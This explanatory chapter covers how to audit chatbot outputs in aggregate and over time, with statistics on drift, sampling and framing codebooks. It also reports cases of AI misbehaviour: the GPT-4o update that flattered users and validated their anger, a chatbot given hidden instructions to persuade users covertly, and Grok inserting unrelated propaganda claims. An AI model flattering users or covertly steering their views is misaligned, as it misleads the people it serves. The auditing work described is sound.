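# Auditing patterns across many AI outputs and over time

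## What an audit of many outputs is, and what produces an answer

An AI audit tests an AI system without needing access to its inner workings. The auditor sends the system chosen requests, collects the replies, and compares them with a stated standard or with one another. An *output* is one text that the system returns to one request. In most audits, a reader or a program passes or fails each output separately for accuracy, safety or tone. An audit of many outputs measures properties that only a collection of texts can have, such as the share of answers that blame landlords for high rents. A *longitudinal audit* repeats the measurement to see whether the share changes.

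These shares matter because chatbots now explain public affairs to many people. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, cite a March 2026 poll in which 46 percent of Americans used AI at least occasionally to get the news. A lean too slight to notice in any one conversation can still reach all of these users. For example, tenants might ask a chatbot why rents have gone up.

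### What lies between the question and the answer

The tenant sees a text box and a reply. The language model is only one of several parts of the system that produces the reply.

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training it on a huge body of writing and then leaves fixed. An app or a programmer requests the model by a name, the *model identifier*, and the company can put a new model behind an old name. OpenAI's *Changelog* for developers records four such replacements behind the identifier "chat-latest" in 2026, on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November. Programmers who want stability can often request a snapshot, a locked version of a model, but OpenAI's *chat-latest* page lists only chat-latest itself as a snapshot. Smaller changes can also happen under an unchanged name.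 In September 2026 OpenAI fixed a fault in how two of its models processed images, kept both names, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

More than one model can also answer within a single conversation. The Decoder reported in 2025 that ChatGPT was passing individual messages on emotional or sensitive topics to a stricter model without notifying the user. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes the same kind of routing as a way to get helpful answers to people in distress. So a tenant who writes that the rent is keeping her awake at night may get her explanation from a different model than a tenant who asks the same question without mentioning lost sleep.

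The company puts its own standing instructions, the *system prompt*, before the tenant's words. Anthropic's *System prompts* page explains that its Claude apps use one at the start of every conversation, and that its periodic updates do not apply to the API, the programming interface through which software sends requests to the model directly. For each current model, Anthropic publishes only the version it uses in some chats with web search turned off. The programmer Simon Willison keeps a history of the published prompts. In Willison (2026), *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, he notes that Claude Haiku 4.5 received a new prompt on 18 January 2026, three months after its first, under the same model name. He also found a new instruction in the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 to explain things in a high-level summary unless the user asks for depth. An instruction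 like that can affect the answer to the rent question, since a summary may have room for two causes where a long answer has room for six.

Web search adds pages found at the time of the request to the model's input. If a newspaper publishes an investigation of landlords' pricing software on Tuesday, Wednesday's answers can change even if the AI company has changed nothing. Memory adds notes from the user's earlier chats, and Anthropic's *Release notes* for August 2026 list it as on by default for individual plans. Two tenants who type identical words can therefore send the model different inputs. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, treat this difference in input as a separate source of variation from any randomness in the model.

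Companies also restrict what the system will produce. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, distinguish safeguards built into the model from separate automated filters that block text before it reaches the user. Their monitoring system, AI Watchman, detected changes in refusals that no company had announced. In August 2025, for instance, GPT-4.1 began to refuse far more material related to Israel.

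A company can change any of these parts without telling the user, and sometimes it changes two within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT, that made its answers markedly more flattering and more ready to validate users' doubts and anger. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not proactively announce it. The company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished it on Friday. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the earlier model, which took about a day. A tenant who asked about rents on Wednesday, Saturday and early Monday would have received answers from three different configurations, all called GPT-4o.

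### Why the same question gets different answers

Even when every part of a system stays fixed, with the same model, the same instructions, no search and no memory, its answers to the same question will usually differ, because most systems choose their words partly at random.

The model builds an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities, and the system draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. With $z_i$ for the score of token $i$, the probability is

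$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the *temperature*, a setting that makes the draw more or less adventurous. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy case with four candidate tokens and scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Their candidates come from a customer-service system, but the arithmetic carries over to the point at which the rent answer is about to name its first cause. At temperature 1 the four exponentials are 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37. They add up to about 19.1, so the leading candidate gets 12.18/19.1, or 64 percent.

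| Temperature | "construction" | "interest" | "migration" | "landlords" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The scores are the same in every row. At temperature 1, about one tenant in fifty gets an answer that starts with landlords, and at temperature 2, about one in thirteen does. Each chosen token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next scores, so an answer that starts with landlords is likely to keep discussing them.

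A system's answers often vary even at temperature 0, where in principle it should always take the highest-scoring token. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) attributes much of this variation to batching. Providers process several users' requests together, and the make-up of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This causes tiny rounding differences, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) got distinct answers from a small OpenAI model in about 24 percent of runs at temperature 0, compared with 99 percent at 0.7. Auditors also cannot always choose the temperature. For example, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does not accept a custom setting.

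A system therefore has a *distribution* of answers to a question, meaning a set of possible answers with a probability for each, and any one answer is a single draw from it. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) gives a procedure for estimating this distribution. The auditor keeps the model, prompt and settings fixed and sends the request $N$ times, each time with no earlier conversation, then sorts the replies into categories and counts them. If $n_i$ of the $N$ replies fall into category $i$, the estimated probability of that kind of answer is $n_i/N$.

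Auditors need to sort outputs because exact wordings rarely repeat in all but very short texts. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ sequences of just twenty tokens. An auditor of the rent question would therefore group the replies by main cause. The grouping is part of the measuring instrument, and Garcia-Lorite and Merino ask auditors to validate it. They also warn that rare answers may never turn up in a finite sample, and that the estimate holds only for the model, prompt and settings that produced it.

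### One answer, many answers, many answers over time

Suppose the gist of the reply to the tenant is that the city has allowed too few new homes, so more people compete for each flat, and that looser planning rules would help. An auditor can describe this text in three ways.

Its *explanation* is the set of causes it gives, here too little building. Its *framing* is broader and includes all the aspects of the subject that it selects and stresses, such as causes, judgements and remedies. This reply presents rents as a supply problem to be fixed through planning law. Another reply could give the same explanation but frame it differently, by focusing on families who have to move and recommending a cap on rents until the new homes are built. *Slant* is how far a text favours one side of a dispute, scored on a stated scale. On a scale from −2 (firmly against rent control) to +2 (firmly for it),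 the first reply might score 0, because it never mentions rent control, and the second perhaps +1.

A person who inspects this one answer can check whether the city issued few building permits and whether the tone is fair. This is a *single-output check*, and the answer would probably pass. But the check can't show whether the next tenant will get the same story.

Suppose an auditor asks the chatbot the question 200 times in one week of March, and 130 of the answers give too little building as the main cause. The 65 percent is an *aggregate pattern*, a property of the set that no single answer has. It does not by itself show that the chatbot is biased, because too little building may well be the main reason rents rose. To call the figure a bias, the auditor needs to compare it with something, such as the spread of views among housing economists.

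*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) used population data as this kind of reference. The study had four language models simulate psychiatric patients. The simulated patients passed a formal check of individual cases, but in every group the study could benchmark, their average depression scores were off by 2.8 to 5.5 points on the PHQ-8, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 24. In two of three comparisons between racial groups, a disparity present in the real population was missing from the simulated one. A clinician reviewing the cases one by one could not have seen these errors.

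The third thing an auditor can inspect is many answers collected at several times. Each round of collection is a *wave*, and the fixed set of questions the auditor asks in every wave is the *question panel*. For a housing audit, the panel might include the rent question and thirty others on mortgages, homelessness and planning. Suppose the share of rent answers that list too little building first is 65 percent in March, 58 percent in June and 41 percent in September. With 200 answers per wave, chance could explain the fall from 65 to 58 percent, but it could hardly explain the fall to 41. *Drift* is a change over time, gradual or sudden, in the distribution of a system's outputs to the same questions.

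Drift covers any such change, whatever the cause, and some drift is appropriate. If interest rates jumped in July, the September answers should mention them more. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked chatbots' scores for political measures from day to day in the weeks before the US midterm elections of November 2026. For every model, answers differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. The study lists possible causes both within the company (altered routing and model updates) and outside it (shifts in public knowledge and sentiment that reach the chatbot through web search). *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot behaviour that can reinforce or lessen harmful patterns of use, also found that the same named model behaved differently at different times, and that chat apps and programming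 interfaces gave different results.

### Where the method comes from

These audits developed from the paired-application test for discrimination. Researchers send employers or landlords two applications that match in everything except one detail, such as a name that suggests the applicant's race, and compare the rates of reply. A difference in rates over many pairs is evidence of discrimination, but a single rejection is not, because an applicant can be turned down for many reasons.

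Latanya Sweeney applied the idea to online advertising in 2013. According to course slides from Penn HCI, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, Google's ads were 25 percent more likely to suggest an arrest record for Black-sounding names than for white-sounding ones. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) then set out research methods for detecting discrimination on internet platforms. One of these, the "sock puppet" audit, uses programs that pose as users, and most chatbot audits use a similar method. Search engines soon became a common subject. *Algorithmic auditing*, a University at Buffalo reading list, includes two 2018 studies by Ronald Robertson and colleagues, one on partisan bias in Google Search and one on the personalisation of political search results.

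The practice of repeating an audit comes from survey research. Pollsters ask the public the same questions in wave after wave, and they keep the wording fixed so that a change in the figures can be read as a change in opinion. Dai and colleagues took 401 of their 421 topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They observe that one-off audits remain the norm, although researchers have long acknowledged the value of repeating them. As Metaxa and Engler point out, researchers typically cannot look up what a chatbot told people last year, so an auditor who begins after a suspected change has no earlier answers to compare with.

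### The order of the work

An auditor who wants to follow the rent answers for a year first asks whether checking single texts would be enough. If not, the auditor must define framing and explanation as variables that can be counted. The auditor can then choose the question panel, the number of repetitions and the dates of the waves, and decide whether to collect answers through the programming interface, the app or the company's own logs. Some audits must also follow whole conversations, or users with a long history. Next, the auditor scores the answers by rules that stay the same in every wave, tests whether any difference between waves exceeds random variation, and looks for the cause of any change that does. Finally, the auditor judges how long the result will hold before the audit needs repeating.

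## Why checking texts one at a time misses a gradual shift

In a gradual shift, every text can pass a single-output check while the system changes how often it gives each of several acceptable answers.

The previous section described two framings of high rents, one about planning rules and one about families who have to move. Both are accurate and civil, and a reviewer would pass either one. If the chatbot uses the planning framing in half of its answers in March and in 60 percent of them in September, the pass rate is still 100 percent in both months.

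### How little one text reveals

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a text indicates that the shift has happened. It is the probability of seeing that text after the shift, divided by the probability of seeing it before. For an answer with framing A, the ratio is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, which is evidence for a shift. For an answer with framing B, it is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, which is weak evidence against one.

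The ratios for separate texts multiply, so ten answers that split six to four, as the September system's would on average, give a combined ratio of $1.2^6 \times 0.8^4 \approx 1.22$. A reviewer who started at 50 percent would then put the chance of a shift at 55 percent.

With logarithms the ratios add up instead of multiplying, so it is possible to give an average amount of evidence per text. In natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and if the shift is real the average is

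$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.5}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.5}\approx 0.109-0.089=0.020 \text{ nats.}$$

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ nats, and reaching them takes about 150 texts on average. With 90 As and 60 Bs, the product of the ratios is 20.5. Luck still matters a good deal with 150 texts. In roughly one in ten sets of that size, the September system would produce 82 As or fewer, and the evidence would point slightly against a real shift.

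Smaller shifts take many more texts to detect. A move from 50 to 70 percent takes about 36 texts, while a move from 50 to 55 percent takes about 600. These figures also assume that the auditor knows the March share exactly. In practice the auditor has to estimate it, which takes more texts (the sample-size formulas are in "Choosing the questions, the repetitions and the timetable").

A reviewer who passes each text and moves on never multiplies the ratios, and so never accumulates the 0.02 nats of evidence from each answer.

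A single bad result also can't establish a pattern. Dan Luu's *A discussion of discussions on AI bias* describes an Asian student who asked an image tool, Playground AI, for a professional profile photo and got back a white face with blue eyes. The company's chief executive replied by asking whether one roll of a die that came up 1 would show that the die always lands on 1. Luu, who is of Vietnamese descent, then ran much the same prompt several times on another profile photo. In one batch of four results, three faces looked very European and the other was ambiguous. Another user asked for portraits of professors in seven subjects, and only one or two of the 28 people in them were not white.

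### Why the flag rate barely moves

Some checks give a graded score and flag only the extremes. Suppose a check scores slant from −3 to +3 and flags any text that scores 2 or more in either direction. If the scores are roughly normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.8, the limits are 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, and the check flags about 1.24 percent of texts. Now suppose the whole distribution moves up by 0.1.

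| Per 10,000 texts | Mean 0 | Mean 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged at +2 or above | 62 | 88 |
| Flagged at −2 or below | 62 | 43 |
| All flags | 124 | 131 |

The flagged share rises from 1.24 to 1.31 percent. These seven extra flags are too few to distinguish from chance, which alone moves the total by about eleven either way. The total barely changes because the shift adds flags at one end of the scale and removes them at the other. An auditor who counted high and low flags separately would see their ratio go from 1:1 to about 2:1, which is a good reason to record whether each flag is high or low.

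Keeping the scores works even better. If the auditor knows the starting mean, about 256 texts are enough to put a rise of 0.1 two standard errors above it. Detecting the same shift from the total flag rate would take about 100,000 texts. The check scores every text in both cases, but it loses information when it reduces each score to pass or fail.

### Omissions, short baselines and reviewers who adapt

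When an answer omits a topic, the reviewer has no sentence to mark. Suppose the share of answers about rent that mention landlords' pricing software falls from 30 to 10 percent. Most answers leave it out in both periods, since no short answer covers everything. An answer without it is only about 1.3 times as likely after the drop as before (0.9/0.7), so each one is weak evidence that the topic is disappearing. The racial disparity missing from the simulated psychiatric patients was an omission of this kind.

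Even an auditor who does count can miss a slow change by comparing each week only with the one before. Suppose the auditor checks 200 of the chatbot's answers a week, and the share of framing A starts at 50 percent and rises by half a percentage point each week. The difference between two weekly shares has a standard error of about 5 points, ten times the weekly rise, so the 52 weekly comparisons will probably show no clear change. After a year, however, the share has reached 76 percent, and a comparison with the first week would show a gap of more than five standard errors.

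People's sense of what is normal may also shift with the outputs. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time, and their own judgements became more biased through the interaction. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports a similar result from a simulated medical task, in which people who had worked with biased recommendations kept making the same kind of error after the recommendations stopped. Neither experiment involved reviewers of chatbot answers, so it is a guess, though a plausible one, that a reviewer who reads framing A all day could come to see it as the neutral way to discuss rents.

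### A launch that passed its checks

The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users in April 2025 had gone through several kinds of testing. OpenAI ran the new model on sets of test questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. It also ran safety evaluations, which mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and had experienced staff try the model by hand. Finally, it ran an A/B test, giving the model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one.

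Results on the test questions were generally good, and users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned with tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems. The company relied on the good test results and user response and released the update, a decision it later said was wrong.

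Its account of the cause also involves changes that each seemed beneficial alone and were combined in the update. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much weight on short-term feedback.

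Individual answers could pass a check even if the system has a problem. It may be perfectly reasonable to reply to an angry tenant that her anger is justified, but the system is at fault if it gives nearly everyone that reply, whatever the facts.

The case is an imperfect example of single-output checks failing, however. The A/B test compared large numbers of outputs, but it measured how much users liked them, which flattery can increase. An aggregate test can only reveal patterns in what it measures. The change was also large and sudden enough that the problem was clear within days. A smaller shift towards flattery, spread over several updates, might have gone unnoticed. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when metrics such as A/B tests look good.

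### Counting words in scientific papers

Researchers can measure a shift in scientific writing across a collection of texts even where they struggle to identify which texts are responsible. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) analysed 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. For each word, they extended the trend of 2021 and 2022 to predict the share of abstracts that would contain it in 2024. They then compared the prediction with the actual share, much as epidemiologists estimate excess deaths.

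Kobak and colleagues found that "delves" appeared in 2024 abstracts 28 times as often as predicted. The share of abstracts containing "potential", a much more common word, was 5.2 percentage points higher than predicted, which suggests that at least 5.2 percent of abstracts had gone through a language model. To raise this lower bound, they grouped such words and counted abstracts containing at least one word from the group. A set of 291 rarer words gave 13.6 percent and a separate set of ten common words gave 13.4 percent, so they estimated that at least 13.5 percent of 2024 abstracts were model-assisted. They state that the method cannot identify which individual abstracts were.

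That bound now looks far too low. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, start from the fact that the observed frequency of a word is a mixture. If $\beta$ is the share of assisted texts, $p_h$ the word's frequency in unassisted texts and $p_m$ its frequency in assisted ones, the observed frequency is $q=(1-\beta)p_h+\beta p_m$, and therefore

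$$\beta=\frac{q-p_h}{p_m-p_h}\geq\frac{q-p_h}{1-p_h}.$$

The earlier method used $q-p_h$ alone, which always gives a smaller bound. In December 2025, for example, the word "these" appeared in 50 percent of abstracts, against a predicted 33 percent. The earlier method gives a bound of 17 percent, while the improved one gives 0.17/0.67, or 25 percent. Holzwarth and colleagues then chose groups of marker words large enough that nearly every assisted text should contain at least one. This brings $p_m$ close to 1, so the bound can serve as an estimate of the share of assisted texts.

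By this estimate, 68 percent of abstracts and 89 percent of full papers showed signs of model assistance in December 2025. The figure for 2024 abstracts is 31 percent, more than twice the earlier bound, although the newer work uses a different collection, made up of open-access papers. In simulations, the method recovered the true share to within two percentage points. Its weakness is that its prediction extends a pre-2023 trend by three years. Authors may have started using words common in model output themselves, or may avoid the best-known ones. A survey in which over 70 percent of respondents reported using language models for writing in mid-2025 gives the estimate some outside support.

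These figures also show why a single word is weak evidence about a single abstract. If 68 percent of abstracts are assisted, "these" must appear in about 58 percent of assisted abstracts and 33 percent of the others. The word is therefore less than twice as likely to appear in an assisted abstract as in an unassisted one.

A program that analyzes the whole abstract can do much better, so single texts can sometimes be classified. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions rewrite 4,000 abstracts published before ChatGPT. They set their detectors to wrongly flag 1 percent of human-written abstracts. A detector trained on the same version that produced the rewrites typically caught 99.9 percent of them. Detectors trained only on the same company's earlier versions caught 26.6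 percent of rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8 percent of those by Muse-Glimmer, a newer model from Meta.

The commercial detector Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human-written abstracts, but it missed between 6.5 and 79.8 percent of the rewrites, depending on the model. A flag is therefore strong evidence about a single text, while a clean result may be very weak evidence.

Counts across a collection can also mislead. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, examined 2.5 million full papers and found 796 words that surged after 2022. Another 71, including "delve", rose and then fell, so an auditor who tracked only "delve" might have concluded in 2025 that researchers were giving up language models. Most of the other trends in the study, such as those in vocabulary richness and paper structure, continued much as before. Removing 105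 stock phrases about licences, data and authors' roles eliminated most of the apparent convergence of biomedical papers on fewer topics.

### Whether such small shifts matter

A lean too slight for any reader to notice may also be too slight to do harm. The best evidence on this comes from experiments on persuasion, and it is mixed.

Chatbots can change people's minds when researchers instruct them to. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The strongest models moved people by about 9 to 12 points compared with a control group. Reading a 200-word message with no conversation moved people by around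 7 points. For GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of a conversation remained a month later.

Experiments with real candidates found a similar pattern. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes how David Rand and colleagues paired 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election with a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports shifts of up to 10 points among opposition supporters in Canada and Poland, and says that a third of the American effect remained after a month. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

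A drifting chatbot is less forceful than that, and a March 2026 study in *Science Advances* is somewhat closer because people had not asked for the influence. Participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty or voting rights for felons while an AI offered biased suggestions to complete their sentences. The abstract, reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, whose stated attitudes moved towards the AI's position. One of the researchers told Science News in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that few people realise this is happening. Particle.news, a news aggregator, reports a shift of roughly half a point on a five-point scale in *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*.

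The strongest support for the sceptic comes from a test in ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version with hidden instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Two other groups used the ordinary version, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

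Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0 to 0.069), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. In a vote on the question, these effects would be about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

This is partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten members of the hidden-persuasion group never encountered it, even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and conversation prompts to the service. The estimated effect was also small among people the arguments did reach, at 0.068 standard deviations. The passages that named basic income had a median length of 54 words per conversation in the hidden-persuasion group, compared with 212 in the open group.

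It is uncertain how much of this applies to the rent answers. A tenant who asks why rents have risen has raised the subject herself and gets a whole answer about it, so the scarcity of openings matters less. None of these experiments measured the effect of a ten-point change in framing, but a generous guess gives an idea of the scale. Suppose reading framing A instead of B makes a tenant ten points more favourable to looser planning rules, as much as a full conversation with a model told to persuade. The drift from 50 to 60 percent changes the framing for one tenant in ten, so the average view would move by one point. If the effect faded as fast as in the British experiments, about 0.4 of a point would be left after a month.

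Even this may be too high, because tenants also hear about rents from neighbours, newspapers and landlords. People who suspect a slant also resist it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), telling people a chatbot was biased against their party made it less persuasive on four of six topics and had almost no effect on the other two.

The choice of chatbot may matter more than how any one chatbot drifts. In the British experiments, GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points and Grok 3 by 9.1. According to Velez and colleagues, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared models from four companies and found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models tend to be the most persuasive. These are differences in how well models persuade when told to, not in how slanted they are. Hackenburg and colleagues found a gap even between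 releases of the same model, with the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o differing by 3.5 points.

But many people are involved. In the week before the 2024 British election, 13 percent of eligible voters used chatbots for information about it, according to a figure cited by Metaxa and Engler. Politics is still a small part of what people discuss with these systems. Velez and colleagues quote an Anthropic analysis of one week in September 2026, in which about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues. They point out that people who bring up politics tend to be the most engaged, and their views are the hardest to change. Even so, they think effects as small as the one they found could matter in a close election. If a million tenants ask about rents, the drift changes the framing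 for 100,000 of them, all in the same direction.

These numbers suggest that a modest drift in framing changes few minds in any one month, though they aren't enough to settle the question for politics.

A lean can also do harm in ways other than persuasion. When a system recommends a treatment, a loan or a job candidate, the person affected may never read the recommendation, and a shift of ten percentage points changes the outcome in one case in ten. OpenAI looked for a pattern that could have such effects when it studied whether answers vary with the user's name (see "Where to collect the answers: programming interface, app or company logs").

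Velez and colleagues argue that hidden persuasion has to show up in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can detect the change by repeatedly asking it the same questions. A company trying to push users broadly to the left or right would have to alter the chatbot's answers on many topics, which would give auditors more chances to notice.

### What single-output checks do better

Averages are a poor way to find rare, severe outputs. If 10 answers in 10,000 are vicious propaganda scoring +3 on the slant scale, they raise the mean by 0.003, less than half its standard error of 0.008. A reviewer who reads any one of the ten will see the problem at once.

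Velez and colleagues recount a change of this obvious kind. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, so people could tell that something had changed without examining 150 texts.

Rare outputs are hard to find. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests, such as one for help with an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. They first sampled one answer per request at temperature 0, then 10,000 per request at temperature 1.

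| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Two models that tied on a single try ended up ten points apart. Even small odds matter when a chatbot is popular. If it handles a million requests a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, it will produce one a day on average. An auditor who samples 1,000 answers has less than a one-in-ten chance of seeing an output that occurs once in 10,000.

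Angell and colleagues found a way to estimate these probabilities with fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, which an outside auditor of a commercial chatbot does not have. Even a good estimate does not keep a dangerous answer from reaching a user. To do that, a company has to check each output before sending it.

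## Turning framing and explanation into variables

Suppose a housing adviser complains that the chatbot now explains high rents differently. To test this, an auditor has to replace "differently" with questions that can be asked of each answer, worded so that two people reading it separately will nearly always agree. The auditor puts these questions and the rules for answering them in a *codebook*, applies it to every answer in each wave, and compares the totals.

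### Four questions from the study of news

Entman (1993), in *Framing*, complained that researchers who study news coverage often defined framing casually, and he proposed his own definition. To frame a subject is to select some parts of it and make them prominent, in a way that favours a particular definition of the problem, account of its causes, moral judgement or remedy. His example is American foreign news during the cold war, which treated certain civil wars as the problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side.

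Each of the four parts can become a question about a text. Two invented answers to the tenant who asks why rents have risen can serve as an example.

> Answer A: Rents have risen mainly because the city has approved too few new homes, so more people compete for each flat. Higher interest rates have also kept would-be buyers renting. Some tenants' groups blame the pricing software that large landlords use. Faster planning approvals would ease the pressure.

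> Answer B: Several things have pushed rents up. Large landlords set rents with software that draws on their competitors' prices. Prosecutors say this lets landlords raise rents together. Building has also been slow. Families on fixed incomes suffer most, and a temporary cap would protect them.

| Part of the frame | Question for the reader | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | What is wrong, and for whom? | Too few homes for the people who want them | Rents that hurt families on fixed incomes |
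| Cause | What brought it about? | Slow approvals, interest rates | Landlords' software, slow building |
| Moral judgement | Whose conduct does the answer criticise? | Nobody's | Landlords', through the prosecutors' accusation |
| Remedy | What should someone do? | Approve homes faster | Cap rents for a time |

Entman notes that one sentence can perform several of these functions, that many sentences perform none, and that a frame need not include all four. Every question therefore needs "none" as a possible value. Readers will probably disagree most about moral judgement. "Too few new homes" might be a criticism of the city or only a comparison of supply with demand, so the codebook needs a rule for such cases.

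A text can also make a point stand out by placing it early, repeating it or linking it to a familiar symbol. Entman therefore objects to studies that add up positive and negative statements as if they all carried equal weight. Answers A and B both mention pricing software and slow building, so listing their topics would miss much of the difference between them.

Wording alone can have a large effect on people's choices. Entman recounts an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When participants were told that one programme would save 200 people, 72 percent chose it over a gamble. When they were told that 400 would die under the same programme, only 22 percent did.

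### What each variable catches and misses

Nine families of variables cover most of what an auditor might want to know about the rent answers.

| Family | What the reader records | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to answer | Full answer, side-step or refusal | Topics the system starts to avoid | Anything about the content of full answers |
| Slant | Position on a stated scale, such as −2 to +2 on rent control | Movement towards one side | Changes that favour neither side |
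| Order and space | Position of each consideration and its share of the words | A point that slides from the first line to the last | Emphasis through vivid wording |
| Causes and responsibility | Causes given, and people or bodies held responsible | A new account of who or what is behind the rise | Whether the account is true |
| Hedging | Words of doubt, and counterarguments | Claims that become firmer or softer | Whether the doubt is justified |
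| Generalising language | Claims about a whole group of people | Stereotypes that spread across answers | Unequal treatment without such a claim |
| Persuasive techniques | Techniques from a fixed list | New ways of pressing a case | Whether anyone changes their mind |
| Sources cited | Number and kind of sources | A move from official statistics to landlords' associations | Sources that shaped the answer without a citation |
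| Omissions | Items on a fixed checklist that do not appear | Topics that disappear | Anything not on the checklist |

Willingness to answer is harder to score than it looks, because a system can side-step a question without refusing it. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, distinguish refusal from avoidance, in which a system offers something related instead of an answer. In their example, a system asked what share of the budget should go to schools replies that schools serve pupils aged 5 to 18.

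Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests, each approaching one topic from two opposing political sides. A language model acting as judge recorded whether both replies were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged the other side, and whether the system refused. Anthropic had a second judge model score a sample, and the two judges differed most over Meta's Llama 4. The *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that the second judge sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one reply seemed helpful and neutral but did not engage with the request. A separate value for replies that sidestep the request might have prevented the disagreement.

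The same evaluation illustrates how strict a variable should be. If it required words such as "although" to appear in the same position in both replies, almost every system would fail. If it compared only the lengths of the replies, it would miss cases where one reply argued much more persuasively than the other. Anthropic chose a level of strictness between these, and an auditor has to make the same choice for each variable.

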